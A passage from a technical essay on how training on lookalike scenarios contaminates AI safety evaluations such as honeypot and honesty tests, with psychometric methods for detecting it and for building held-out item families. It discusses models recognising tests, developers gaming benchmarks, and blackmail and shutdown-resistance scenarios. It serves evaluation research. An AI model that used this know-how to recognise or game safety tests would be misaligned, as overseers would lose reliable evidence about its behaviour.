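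Dekoninck and colleagues regard a gain specific to one benchmark as by far the least severe kind of contamination, partly because two benchmarks for the same task can differ for reasons unrelated to contamination. That ranking is reasonable when the benchmark measures something useful in itself. But a honeypot score is useful mainly as evidence about how a model behaves in other situations, so this kind of contamination may be the most serious for safety tests.

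The method is also less reliable in safety testing because the other models may have trained on similar scenarios. If they have, a high benchmark score will look normal for a model at that level, and δ will shrink. In the example, if such training raised H(82) from 80 to 92, δ would be only 4 points. Dekoninck and colleagues note that contaminated reference models make the test less likely to flag a model, which protects innocent developers but would also hide a practice common to the whole industry.

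ConStat estimates its uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the other models and the individual test items. When items are clones, resampling them individually would make the intervals much too narrow, for the same reason as in the worked audit. An auditor would have to resample whole families of clones.

### False alarms

The before-and-after comparison removes any constant difference in difficulty between the two groups of families, but it can still mislead if the groups start from very different rates. Suppose misbehaviour on the trained families falls from 24% to 4% as before, but the held-out families start at only 5%. Suppose also that the training was general and improved the model's log-odds of behaving well by the same amount everywhere, as a rise in θ would in the two-parameter model if all the items had the same discrimination. The rate on the held-out families would then fall from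 5% to about 0.7%, which is 4.3 points compared with 20 on the trained families. The auditor would report a template-specific gain of nearly 16 points when there was none. Choosing held-out families with similar starting rates avoids this error, and comparing changes in log-odds reduces it.

The held-out families may also measure something different from the templates. Two tests with similar purposes can show different trends even when nobody is coaching. Koretz notes that in the 1970s, Iowa pupils' scores on one standardised test fell nearly twice as fast as the same cohorts' scores on another test a year later. A modest gap between two sets of safety scenarios could similarly arise because one set involves blackmail and the other involves obeying a dishonest employer. The sensitivity check described earlier helps test for this. If training that teaches the construct by other means changes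 scores on both sets by similar amounts, the sets probably measure much the same thing.

Training adds noise that more test items can't remove. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on harmless instructions and then gave them 440 harmful requests. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the model from one run fulfilled 73% of the requests and the model from another fulfilled 82%.

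A difference of 9 points between identical training runs is more than twice the 4-point general improvement in the worked audit. The subtraction cancels a lucky seed's effect on the template-specific gain if the seed makes the model safer everywhere, but not if the effect varies between scenarios. The standard error of 6.6 points does not fully cover this risk, because it describes one trained model. To measure the effect of the training data, the developer would have to repeat the training with several seeds and calculate the gap for each.

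In the same experiments, fine-tuning on harmless data made every model substantially less safe. This effect can hide a real benefit from the safety examples. Suppose that training on an equal amount of unrelated text would have raised misbehaviour by 4 points on both groups of families. Misbehaviour on the held-out families fell by only 4 points, from 22% to 18%, but it would have been 8 points lower than after training on the unrelated text. The template-specific gain would still be 16 points. To find out whether the lookalikes did any general good, an auditor therefore needs a control model trained on unrelated text.

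How test items are written can also create or remove a gap. Models often do worse on questions about material from after their training cutoff, and researchers have widely taken this drop as a sign that the older questions had leaked. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) found in *Test of Time* that the drop depends heavily on how the questions are made. Fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from a set of texts gave a very different pattern over time from questions that a language model wrote about the same texts. Earlier work had found a clear drop on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, but a simple rewrite of the problems by a language model removed the drop for the same models.

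An auditor who has a language model rewrite a benchmark and finds no drop in scores has not shown that the original was clean. Who wrote the items also matters when comparing trained and held-out families. If a language model wrote the training clones and people wrote the held-out families, a gap between them might reflect style instead of template. If the same language model wrote both, the trained model may have learned to behave well in any story in that style, and the gain would look more general than it is. To separate the two effects, the auditor can have each writer produce items for both the trained and the held-out families. A gap between trained and held-out families within each writer's items comes from the templates, and a gap between writers within the same family comes from the style.

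## Can response patterns reveal training on the templates?

Response patterns can reveal that a model has trained on a few of a test's families, but not that it has trained on all of them equally, because its answers then look just like those of a model with a higher θ. Exam boards have several statistics for finding leaked questions, and researchers have begun to apply them to language models. These statistics detect unevenness, such as answers to some items that are better than the answers to the rest would predict.

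### Traces of a leaked question

Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2016), in *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?*, simulated a leak in a German admission test for medical students. They used the real answers of 920 applicants to 80 questions, 11 of which had appeared the year before. They picked 92 applicants to represent cheaters and replaced 90% of their answers to those 11 questions with correct ones.

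The leaked questions became easier and discriminated less, because weak applicants now got them right too. They also became *locally dependent*. Under IRT, once θ is known, success on one question should not help to predict success on another. After the leak it did, because someone who knew one leaked question probably knew the others. A combination of these three signs identified all 11 leaked questions and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. With half as many cheaters, it identified 91% of the leaked questions, and with even fewer it was unreliable.

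Training on a template should leave similar traces if only some models have done it. But clones are always locally dependent to some degree, because a model that misbehaves in one clone will often misbehave in the next. An auditor would have to show that the dependence is stronger than usual for clones.

Exam boards also watch for drift, a change in a question's difficulty or discrimination from year to year. Many studies cited in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* found that questions drift in the expected direction after test-takers disclose them. However, a question also gets easier when applicants are better prepared. To separate the two causes, the board has to put both years on one scale using questions it knows have not leaked, but it can't identify those questions until both years are on one scale. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest either relying on local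 dependence, which needs no common scale, or assuming that this year's applicants are about as able as last year's, an assumption nobody can make about language models.

### Improbable answers from one model

Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a test-taker's answers are, given their ability. If someone has a 90% chance of passing an easy item and a 20% chance of passing a hard one, the probability of passing only the easy item is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The probability of passing only the hard one is 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. Both patterns give a score of one out of two, but the second is suspicious.

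The statistic *l*<sub>z</sub> extends this idea to a whole test. It takes the logarithm of the probability of all the observed answers, subtracts the value expected at the test-taker's θ, and divides by the standard deviation. A strongly negative *l*<sub>z</sub> means that the pattern of answers is improbable at that θ.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used *l*<sub>z</sub> to audit language models, with item statistics from their study of eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately. Separate fits matter because person fit assumes that a test measures one trait. Without them, a model that is strong on one trait and weak on another would wrongly look suspicious.

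The eight benchmarks together measure more than one trait. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' θ values, and three factors explained 77%. The researchers named these three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01, so an average over all eight benchmarks is hard to interpret as a measure of safety. The third factor is less certain, since some of the researchers' criteria favoured a two-factor solution.

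They also built three fixed tests of 25 items each, one for each factor. These ranked new models much as the full benchmarks did, with correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89. Randomly chosen items did nearly as well for refusal strictness and contextual harm (0.90 and 0.87) but much worse for truthfulness (0.67). About ten adaptively chosen items were enough to rank models on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. However, ten answers show very little of a model's response pattern. The audits used 196 items from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for which refusal counts as the right answer.

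In each audit, the researchers used a system prompt to tell the model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every request, only to the kind of harm the model handled worst, or only to requests with a trigger phrase. They phrased it plainly, as a persona, or with an incentive. They flagged a run if its *l*<sub>z</sub> was as low as those of the lowest 10% of 171 ordinary models, so the audit also flags one ordinary model in ten. The table shows how many runs they flagged.

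| Requests covered by the instruction | Plain | Persona | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Those with a trigger phrase | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Person fit flagged 80–100% of the runs in which the model changed its behaviour selectively. When the model refused more of everything, it looked like an ordinary cautious model, and person fit flagged only 18% of runs under the plain framing and 20% under the persona framing. That is four of 21 runs, and false alarms alone would produce about two.

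The first row is encouraging because extra caution in one category of harm resembles what training on one family might produce. But these changes came from prompts, and the researchers did not train any model on clones. The effects of training might also spread to neighbouring families, which would make the pattern smoother and harder to detect. Even a correct flag would not show that the gain came from contamination, because a developer who had genuinely fixed the model's worst category would produce the same pattern.

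A second check in the same study compares the model's θ on a 40-item test with its earlier θ. It flagged 84% of the runs with uniform caution, and the two checks together caught 94–97% of runs of each type. The θ comparison works well when a company claims to be serving the same model as before, because θ should then stay the same. It doesn't help with a newly trained model, since safety training is supposed to raise θ.

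### Items that favour one group

An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if it is easier for one group than for another at the same θ. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, review the standard ways to find it. The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts people into bands by total score and compares the two groups' odds of success within each band. The logistic regression method predicts success from the score, the group and their product. DIF is uniform if the group has the same effect at every score, and non-uniform otherwise.

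A leaked item should show DIF between those who have seen it and those who have not, but DIF has many other causes. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared language models' answers to the same questions in different languages. On average, 48.3% of the items in MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, and 31.8% of MMLU items showed significant DIF relative to English. Imperfect translation or a weaker command of the language could explain this without any leak.

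It is also hard to know which language models belong in which group. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, first tried grouping models by whether their training ended before a benchmark came out. In a set of 12 models, 9 of 11 benchmarks had no clean model for comparison. A larger set of 69 models included a few clean ones, but they were old and weak. The sign of the estimated effect on GSM8K then depended on how the researchers averaged over items.

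They therefore compared each model's scores on original questions with its scores on paraphrases of them, using the 74 models that Dekoninck and colleagues had fine-tuned for ConStat, most of them on test items. Models trained on the original test items scored about 19 points higher on the originals than on the paraphrases, after adjustment for difficulty. The comparison did not detect models trained on the paraphrases, but those models scored 33 points higher on the paraphrases than on newly written items of the same kind.

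Two further models had trained only on the benchmark's official training questions. Xiao and Cheng found no gap for them (−1.2 points) and count this as a success, because such practice is legitimate. But these are new questions of the same kind as the test questions, which is close to what a developer would use to train on a template, so the result also shows that the method can miss template-level contamination.

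The researchers also found that 47 public models ranked almost identically on the original and paraphrased questions, with a correlation of 0.997. This suggests that memorised wording had little effect on the rankings, but practice on the templates would help equally with both versions. Xiao and Cheng acknowledge that a developer could evade their audit by training on fresh variants.

### When training reaches every family

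A small addition to the two-parameter model shows why some training must escape detection. Let γ be the extra advantage that one model has in one family. The probability that it passes an item in that family is then

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ + γ − b)))

Psychometricians use models of this form for testlets, groups of questions about the same reading passage. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm* that the extra term works like a shift in the person's ability for that testlet alone.

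Suppose a test has five families, all with a = 1 and b = 0, and a model starts with θ = 0. Training on clones of two families gives it a γ of 1.5 in each. It then passes 82% of items in those families and 50% in the others. With enough clones, an auditor can detect this difference and estimate it as 1.5 logits.

Now suppose that the model trains on all five families and gains 1.5 in each. It passes 82% of items everywhere. A model with θ = 1.5 and no special advantage in any family would do exactly the same. In general, anyone can add a constant c to every γ and subtract it from θ:

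(θ − c) + (γ + c) = θ + γ

Training on every template family and a real rise in ability (θ) predict the same probability of passing each item, whatever the items' discriminations and difficulties. No statistic calculated from these passes and failures can therefore separate the two explanations, including person fit, tests for differential item functioning (DIF) and measures of local dependence. An auditor needs evidence from outside these answers, such as results on held-out families.

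The same ambiguity arises when researchers compare groups of people. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) cites a theorem that a constant shift of this kind is the only ambiguity when there are at least three items and the groups are large. Researchers can therefore recover the differences between items, but they cannot determine the point from which to measure them.

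Even when a model has been trained on only some of the families, the auditor needs an assumption to work out which ones. In the example with two trained families, the same responses could also occur if the model had improved to θ = 1.5 and the other three families were unusually hard for it. Psychometricians usually assume that most items are unaffected. One method based on this assumption, which Wallin and Huang illustrate with five items, selects the explanation with the smallest total of item-specific effects. When the items discriminate equally, this sets the median effect to zero. Applied to families, the method correctly identifies the trained ones if there are two out of five. If three are trained, an auditor using it would wrongly conclude that θ has risen by 1.5 and that the two untrained families are unusually hard.

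In *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023), Wallin, Chen and Moustaki developed a method for cases where nobody knows who cheated or which questions leaked. It too assumes that relatively few items are affected. Wallin and Huang list widespread DIF, and DIF that mostly favours one group, as unsolved problems. Template training could easily cause both, since it may cover the whole test and is meant to help the model pass.

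The argument assumes that training shifts every family by the same amount and changes nothing else, which may not hold for a model that has learned a simple rule. At θ = 0, a model would pass 73% of items with b = −1 and 27% of items with b = 1. A real rise in ability to θ = 1.5 would change these rates to 92% and 62%. A rule that works for every clone might instead raise both to 95%, and an auditor could notice that difficulty no longer affected the pass rate. But an auditor has no pattern to examine if the model passes every item, and Haiku 4.5 came close to doing so on its honeypot suite.

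Data other than passes and failures might also help. For human exams, *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (2019) combines answers with response times to look for cheats and leaked questions at the same time. The nearest equivalent for a language model might be how long it reasons before answering. Brief reasoning could be a sign of training on the templates, but a capable model could also reason briefly because the problem is easy for it.

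### Practice without unusual patterns

Human practice seems to produce the kind of gain that these statistics miss. According to the Graz review, several studies compared people who had prepared for a test in different ways or to different degrees, and found neither uniform nor non-uniform DIF. Yet the gains did not extend to broader abilities. If practice makes all the items easier by about the same amount, the whole gain will show up as a higher θ, and a DIF analysis will flag no items.

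The lack of differential item functioning (DIF) shows only that practice helped about equally across the items, so it is no evidence that a gain is general. Exam boards can sometimes detect a leak from the answers alone because a leak usually affects some questions and not others.

Published questionnaires that measure dispositions raise a similar problem. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires about personality, values, moral views and "dark" traits such as narcissism. When the researchers hid the key word in an item, the models supplied it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. Recall of whole items was weaker. The average model's version was no closer to the original than a general definition of the trait was, although GPT-5 did considerably better.

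The models were also good at producing a score on request. When asked to choose the answer that would earn a given score on an item, they missed by 0.45 points on average, and GPT-5 missed by only 0.10. Random choices would have missed by 1.73 points on a five-point scale and 2.17 on a six-point scale.

Han and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of contamination. That is reasonable for the hidden words, but a careful reader who had never seen a questionnaire could often work out which answer makes someone look sociable. The models were also asked to do this, so the experiment doesn't show whether they do it in an ordinary test. Still, a model that aimed for the same trait on every item would answer as consistently as a person who really had it, and person fit would have little to detect. In many safety tests, including the email test, it is just as easy to work out which answer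 looks good.

### How much data does an audit need?

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the number of items needed to detect exposure 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate:

number of items ≈ (2.49 / (αe))²

Here α is the share of the benchmark that the model has seen, and e is the difference between its average results on seen and clean items, divided by the standard deviation on clean items. If the model has seen a tenth of the benchmark and e is 0.5, the audit needs about 2,500 items. In the researchers' own tests, the formula was unreliable when it gave a small number of items, so it is at best a guide.

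The method assumes that training on some items does not change how the model behaves on the others. Template training breaks this assumption because it also raises the model's scores on unseen clones. As the gap between seen and unseen clones closes, e approaches zero and the required number of items grows without limit.

The number of models is also a constraint, because the item statistics come from other models' answers. Human exams often have thousands of test-takers, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had at most 192 models. To test how stable their estimates were, they split the models in half, picked the 25 most discriminating items using one half, and re-estimated those items' discrimination using the other. The items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Treating extreme values as unlikely from the start raised these figures to 68% and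 76%, which still leaves a lot of error. The models are also not independent, since 36 of the 192 are versions of Qwen.

An auditor looking for template training also needs to know how much γ normally varies. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rates differed widely between scenarios, and such differences can arise without training on clones. Judging whether a γ of 1.5 is unusual requires comparable results from many models that have not trained on the family.

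As with ConStat, no model stands out if every model in the comparison has trained on the family. Including models from before the template existed would help, but Xiao and Cheng found that such models may be too few and too weak to make a fair comparison.

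## How can a safety evaluation be built to resist template training?

Testers can best protect an evaluation by measuring one construct with many different families of test items, keeping some families away from every developer, and retiring a family once a developer could have trained on it. Each step has some support from exam practice or from experiments on models, but the procedure as a whole is untested. Honesty about one's own mistakes is a useful example. The obvious template for it, in which an assistant discovers its own error and should admit it, would be very easy to train for.

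### Defining the construct

The tester first decides what counts as a pass. Here, a model that has made a mistake and seen evidence of it passes if it tells the people affected before they rely on the faulty work, whether or not they ask.

This definition leaves out the skill of finding mistakes. A model can't report an error it never noticed, so the evidence should be easy to see, and the tester should check that the model recognises the error when asked to look for it. The evaluation must also penalise confessing too readily. Otherwise a model that apologises for everything would get a perfect score, just as a model that refuses everything gets the top score for caution.

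The tester then lists the features of a scenario and the effect each should have.

| Feature | Examples | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to stay silent | Nobody else will find out; the user has just praised the work; a correction means hours of extra work | Honesty becomes harder |
| Facts that change the right response | A colleague made the error; the user already knows; there is no error | A confession becomes wrong or unnecessary |
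| Surface details | Names, industry, file format | None |

The pressures are radicals, and the tester varies them on purpose. A fully honest model would confess under any of them, but less honest models should respond differently from one another. The tester can use the facts in the second row to make decoys, which catch a model that has learned to confess in every story of this kind. The tester still has to check the third row in trials.

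### Matched families

Under the assumptions used earlier, 60 families with five clones each give about as much evidence as 136 independent items. The families have to differ in more than their setting. In one family, a coding assistant has overwritten a results file and rebuilt it with the wrong settings, and no log records what happened. In another, a support assistant has told a customer the wrong refund deadline, the customer has just praised it, and correcting the mistake means reopening a closed case.

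Suppose trials show that a hidden mistake adds 0.8 to an item's difficulty, praise adds 0.5 and extra work adds 0.3. The first family then has a difficulty of 0.8, and so does the second (0.5 + 0.3). The two families are *psychometrically matched*, meaning they are equally hard but have different radicals.

Clones are also equally hard, but they are all hard for the same reason. A model trained on hundreds of stories about hidden mistakes might learn to report whatever the logs leave out, which would help little when the pressure comes from a friendly customer. If the model also improves on the customer family, that is better evidence of general honesty. Because the families are equally hard, the tester can replace one with the other without changing the test's difficulty.

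*Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a 2025 review from Graz, reports that matched items have helped prevent disclosure and reduce retest effects in people, but describes the demands on test construction as "rather severe". A generator can produce only as many distinct difficulties as it has templates, and the generators in the review had between six and about 60. Experts are also unreliable judges of difficulty, with predictions that correlated with the measured values at anywhere from 0.10 or less to 0.80.

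Predictions based on an item's radicals are more accurate. They correlated with measured difficulty at 0.70 to 0.90 in most studies of generators based on a theory of how people solve the items, and at 0.89 to 0.96 for the most tightly controlled generators. But those generators produce number series, mental rotation puzzles and similar items, which psychologists have studied for decades. Testers have no comparably good theory of what makes honesty hard for a language model. A feature can also be a radical for one model and an incidental for another, as the assistant's motive was in the blackmail test. Two families may therefore match for one model but not for another.

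Checking that two families match takes many runs. If both have a failure rate of about 20% and the tester runs 100 clones of each, the 95% interval for the difference extends 11 points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points either way takes about 490 clones of each family, and the tester has to repeat this for every model.

Test developers usually discard 10% to 30% of generated items after trying them out, although one group of generators loses 1% or less by blocking features known to cause problems. If families failed at the usual rate, a tester who wanted 60 usable ones would have to write between 67 and 86.

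### Trying the families on several models

Petri, an open-source tool first released by Anthropic, is a useful guide to trials. One AI model, the auditor, acts out a scenario with the model being tested, and another model scores the transcript. The auditor works from a short written instruction, called a seed, that tells it what to test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) recommends trying draft seeds on a few models, sometimes including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. If an older model misbehaves, the tester knows the scenario can elicit misbehavior. If no model hides a mistake in a family, the tester can't tell whether the models are honest or the family puts no pressure on them to hide mistakes.

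Trials can also reveal that a supposedly harmless edit has changed the item. To make tests look more realistic, Anthropic rewrote seeds and added a filter for implausible moves by the auditor. Together these changes cut evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But the opportunities to misbehave now came later in the conversation, surrounded by routine material, and some models missed them. In the honesty test, if the evidence of a mistake were buried in a long log, some models would also miss it, so silence would no longer show dishonesty.

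The trials should cover models from several developers, so that the families are not tuned to one developer's models. They should also use models with public weights, run on the tester's own hardware. Otherwise a developer would gain access to the families before their first real use.

### Reserving and retiring whole families

If 90 families remain after the trials, the tester could randomly assign 15 to be published for practice, 60 to scoring and 15 to a reserve. All the clones of a family must stay in the same group. The reserve families provide the held-out comparison described earlier. If a developer can keep the prompts and train on them, the tester gives that developer each scored family only once.

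The tester should set the rules for retiring a family of items before seeing any scores, or it will be tempted to drop families on which a favoured model does badly. It might retire a family when someone leaks one of the items, when a developer reports training on similar scenarios, or when failures fall much faster in that family than in the reserve. It has to retire the whole family, not just the leaked item.

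A drop in an item's ability to separate models is another warning sign. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) presents a model in which exposure reduces this ability, so that the useful information gradually concentrates in the few items that are still hard and unexposed. However, a family also stops separating models when all of them have become honest. Comparing it with the reserve families helps to distinguish the two cases. A retired family can still be used to check whether a known fault has returned.

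### Language models as item writers

Language models could draft 90 families in an afternoon, but there is little evidence on how good such items are. When the Graz review appeared, most studies had only asked experts to rate the items, and few had tried them on test-takers. Advocates of the method recommend keeping experts involved throughout.

For template training, the greater danger is that the same model writes both the training data and the test. If a developer asks Claude for 10,000 stories about an AI that has made a mistake, and a tester separately asks Claude for 60, the two sets could easily share plots and phrasing even though nobody copied anything. The tester's held-out families would then overlap with the training data, so they would not really be held out.

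A similar risk applies to evaluation awareness. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that training on honeypots or superficially similar examples might make a model better at recognising tests. This could happen, for instance, if the same process generates the training examples and the tests, and its output differs from real use.

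Generated tests contain recognisable traces. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri coding test and one from real use, and asked it to identify the test. The judge mistook the Petri transcript for the real one in only 4.6% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. The figure rose to 32.8% when the auditor, the model that generates the tests, could draw on real system prompts, tools and code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both auditor and judge, so it may have been unusually good at recognising its own style.

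A model can sometimes recognize a test from its plot. In a scenario about resisting shutdown, using real materials alone left the figure near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the real materials raised it only to 19.3%. A test of honesty about a coding error has an advantage here because its plot is ordinary.

The remedy is to have independent models and people write the test scenarios. The tester can ask which models wrote the developer's training data and use different ones, with instructions the developer has not seen. Different models may still write in similar ways because they learn from much of the same text, so people who have not read the training scenarios should write at least the reserve families.

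### Petri and Bloom as generators

Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds tools for AI evaluation, is now responsible for Petri. According to its *Inspect Petri*, the tool comes with over 170 built-in seeds, all of them public. Each seed is in effect a template, a single paragraph from which the auditor invents a user, writes the system prompt and conducts the conversation. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A developer could use the tool itself to generate thousands of clones from the seeds, though this does not mean that any developer has trained on them.

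Users can write private seeds instead. The auditor would still improvise the details differently in every run, which adds variety within a family. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that this also makes repeats of one scenario hard to compare. It is then harder to tell whether a small change in score comes from the model or from the auditor.

Bloom, a companion tool, also writes the scenarios. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes how a language model takes a description of a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and produces a set of scenario seeds and a scoring guide. A tester could enter the definition of honesty about mistakes and have a test the same day. But if the model misses a form of dishonesty, such as admitting a small error to hide a large one, both the scenarios and the scoring guide may omit it.

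Bloom also has a diversity setting that creates item families. At 0.2, a suite of 50 items consists of ten base scenarios and four variations of each, which makes ten families of five (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). With the within-family correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, the 50 items provide about as much information as 23 independent ones. A higher setting gives more base scenarios, but one model still writes them all from one description.

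Example transcripts can make a suite resemble a template that developers already know. Gupta and colleagues gave Bloom one transcript from the published blackmail test to build a suite on self-preservation, and two from another published test to build one on sabotage. They also compared suites made with and without examples for a test of whether models favour themselves. Without examples, Claude Opus 4.1 tended to write a different but equally valid kind of scenario. A tester who wants new families should therefore leave published examples out.

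Changing the generator changes the test, which is a good sign for independence but complicates measurement. When different models wrote questions to test for political bias, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4's leaned towards the Democrats more than any other model's. The model that conducted the conversations also mattered. In tests for one artificial quirk, becoming peppier over a conversation, GPT-5 separated the quirky model from the normal one by about 1 point on a ten-point scale, compared with about 6 for the best alternative. A tester who uses several generators has to try out each one's families separately before combining the scores.

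Both tools suit practice families and first drafts. For scored families, a tester would need private seeds and more than one auditor. Petri 2.0's results came from two auditors and three judges. Gupta and colleagues warn that evaluation awareness could worsen if Bloom's output enters future training data, which is a reason to keep even discarded drafts private.

### Can an old benchmark be updated instead?

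Rewriting an existing test takes much less work than inventing new families, but it has worked poorly. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined 20 ways of updating a contaminated benchmark in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, using ten models and five benchmarks. They trained each model on the original questions and then tested it on updated ones.

They measured *fidelity*, the share of questions on which an uncontaminated model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the update. They also measured *resistance*, the share of updated questions on which a model's result stays the same after it trains on the originals. The table shows some of the results on MMLU after heavy contamination, averaged over the models.

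| Update | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.859 |
| Six kinds of rewording and reordering combined | 0.686 | 0.889 |
| New questions in a similar style | 0.696 | 0.893 |
| New questions on recalling related facts | 0.655 | 0.965 |

Sixteen of the methods were meant to preserve each question's meaning. Some of them improved resistance to contamination on some benchmarks, but none did significantly better on all five than leaving the questions unchanged. The other four methods generated questions with a different meaning. They resisted contamination better on both benchmarks where Sun and colleagues tried them, but their low fidelity suggests that the new questions no longer measured quite the same thing as the originals.

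Even a small rewrite can make the answer key wrong. One rewriting method turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer incorrect. In the honesty test, a rewrite might have the user ask directly whether anything went wrong, which would remove much of the incentive to stay silent.

These models had trained on the original questions, so the experiment measured how well rewriting protects against memorised items. Rewriting should protect even less against template training, because a reworded item is another clone of the kind the model has already practised on.

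An updated test can also look successful when it isn't. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied a different remedy, which changes how a contaminated model generates its answers and leaves the benchmark as it is. Researchers usually judge such methods by whether the model's average score returns to that of a clean model. By this standard, one method looked nearly perfect on school mathematics problems, cutting the gap between the two averages from 0.319 to 0.024.

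The average hid large errors in both directions, because the method suppressed correct answers too much on some questions and too little on others. Hou and colleagues therefore introduced SA-PPG, short for Stratified Aggregate of Per-question Probability Gaps. They sample 50 answers to each question to estimate p, the treated model's chance of success, and p₀, the clean model's. They sort the questions into groups by p₀ and calculate

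SA-PPG = average over groups of (average of |p − p₀| within the group)

A score of zero means every question is back to normal. The method that had looked nearly perfect scored 0.293, barely better than the 0.326 for doing nothing. The grouping matters because the clean model was weak. Without it, a method that made the model fail every question would have scored 0.219, better than the 0.379 for doing nothing.

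The same reasoning applies to a new version of a safety test. Suppose a model hides 20% of its mistakes in the old version, both when the pressure comes from praise and when it comes from a low risk of discovery. If it hides 5% under praise and 35% under a low risk of discovery in the new version, the average is still 20%, but the two versions are not equivalent. The tester needs to compare them separately for each type of family.

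### Keeping old and new versions on one scale

When a test replaces retired families, the new ones may be harder or easier, so raw scores from different years are not comparable. A safety test could link its versions as exam boards do, by using some of the same families, called anchors, in both the old and new versions.

Suppose the anchors had an average difficulty of 0.2 in the old version. The analysis of the new version starts from its own zero point and puts the same anchors at −0.4. Adding 0.6 to every difficulty and every θ in the new analysis puts both versions on one scale. (If the two analyses also use different units, the tester has to stretch one scale as well as shift it.)

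This only works if the anchors are as hard as before. If new models have practised on similar scenarios and find the anchors 0.5 easier, the anchors' difficulty comes out at −0.9 in the new analysis. The tester then adds 1.1 instead of 0.6, and every new model scores 0.5 too high for honesty. Test preparation distorts state exam scales in the same way.

The anchor families therefore most need protection, yet the tester must reuse them. Replacing them regularly limits their exposure, because each set then links only two versions. But errors accumulate with each link. If the links' errors are independent and each has a standard error of 0.1, a comparison across five links has a standard error of about 0.22.

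With language models, the tester can avoid the conflict by giving both versions of the test to the same models instead of repeating items across versions. A panel of models with public weights could take both versions on the tester's own hardware. If the panel does worse on the new families, those families are harder, and the tester can adjust for the difference without reusing any family.

This method works only if the panel has not trained on either version. The panel's models will also become outdated, and a weak old model may be a poor guide to how hard a family is for a strong new one. The tester would have to add newer models gradually and check that the same families are hard for both the newer and older models.

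### Separation and disclosure

Families stay held out only if the people who write training data don't know them. The people who write the honesty test should therefore not work on training, and the training team should have no access to their drafts, prompts or generators. This is hard to arrange inside one company, where the staff who understand a failure best are often the ones asked to fix it. Using an outside tester makes it easier. Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian Labs to keep the tool independent of any AI company, although its seeds are still public.

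A rule also needs checks, because developers break their own rules by accident. According to Redwood Research, a technical error exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and had earlier affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing. Redwood thinks a review of 100 random samples would probably have caught the error, and the chance of missing an 8% problem in that many samples is only about 1 in 4,000. But if lookalike scenarios make up one in 10,000 training episodes, 100 samples have only a 1% chance of including one. A reviewer who knows the families, and has no part in training, would need to search for lookalikes deliberately.

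Current reports rarely provide the information outsiders need. Angulo and colleagues had two coders examine 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Only 8% fully reported a control for contamination by familiar patterns, the category that includes clones. They propose a disclosure form with four fields: the groups of items behind a score, the effort put into getting the best performance, the contamination controls, and whether others can regenerate the test. "Unknown" is a valid entry because a company may be unable to tell what was in the text it collected from the web.

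The form would still fail to detect template training. A reporter can mark the pattern type as controlled after publishing the difference between scores on original and altered items, but this difference can be close to zero even after training on thousands of clones. Developers should also have to say whether they trained on scenarios that resemble the test, how many they used, and which people or models wrote them. Anthropic disclosed part of this for Sonnet 4.5.

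Publishing some families for practice gives every developer the same preparation. The Graz review recommends that practice items match the real ones in format and range of difficulty but use different combinations of radicals. For the honesty test, the practice families might combine praise with a low risk of discovery, while the scored ones combine praise with a costly correction. MLCommons, an industry consortium, partly follows this approach in its AILuminate safety benchmark, which has public practice prompts and a hidden set for official scores. Hiding the scored prompts prevents developers from training on them directly, but if both sets come from the same templates, training on the public prompts also prepares a model for the hidden ones.

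### Costs and secrecy

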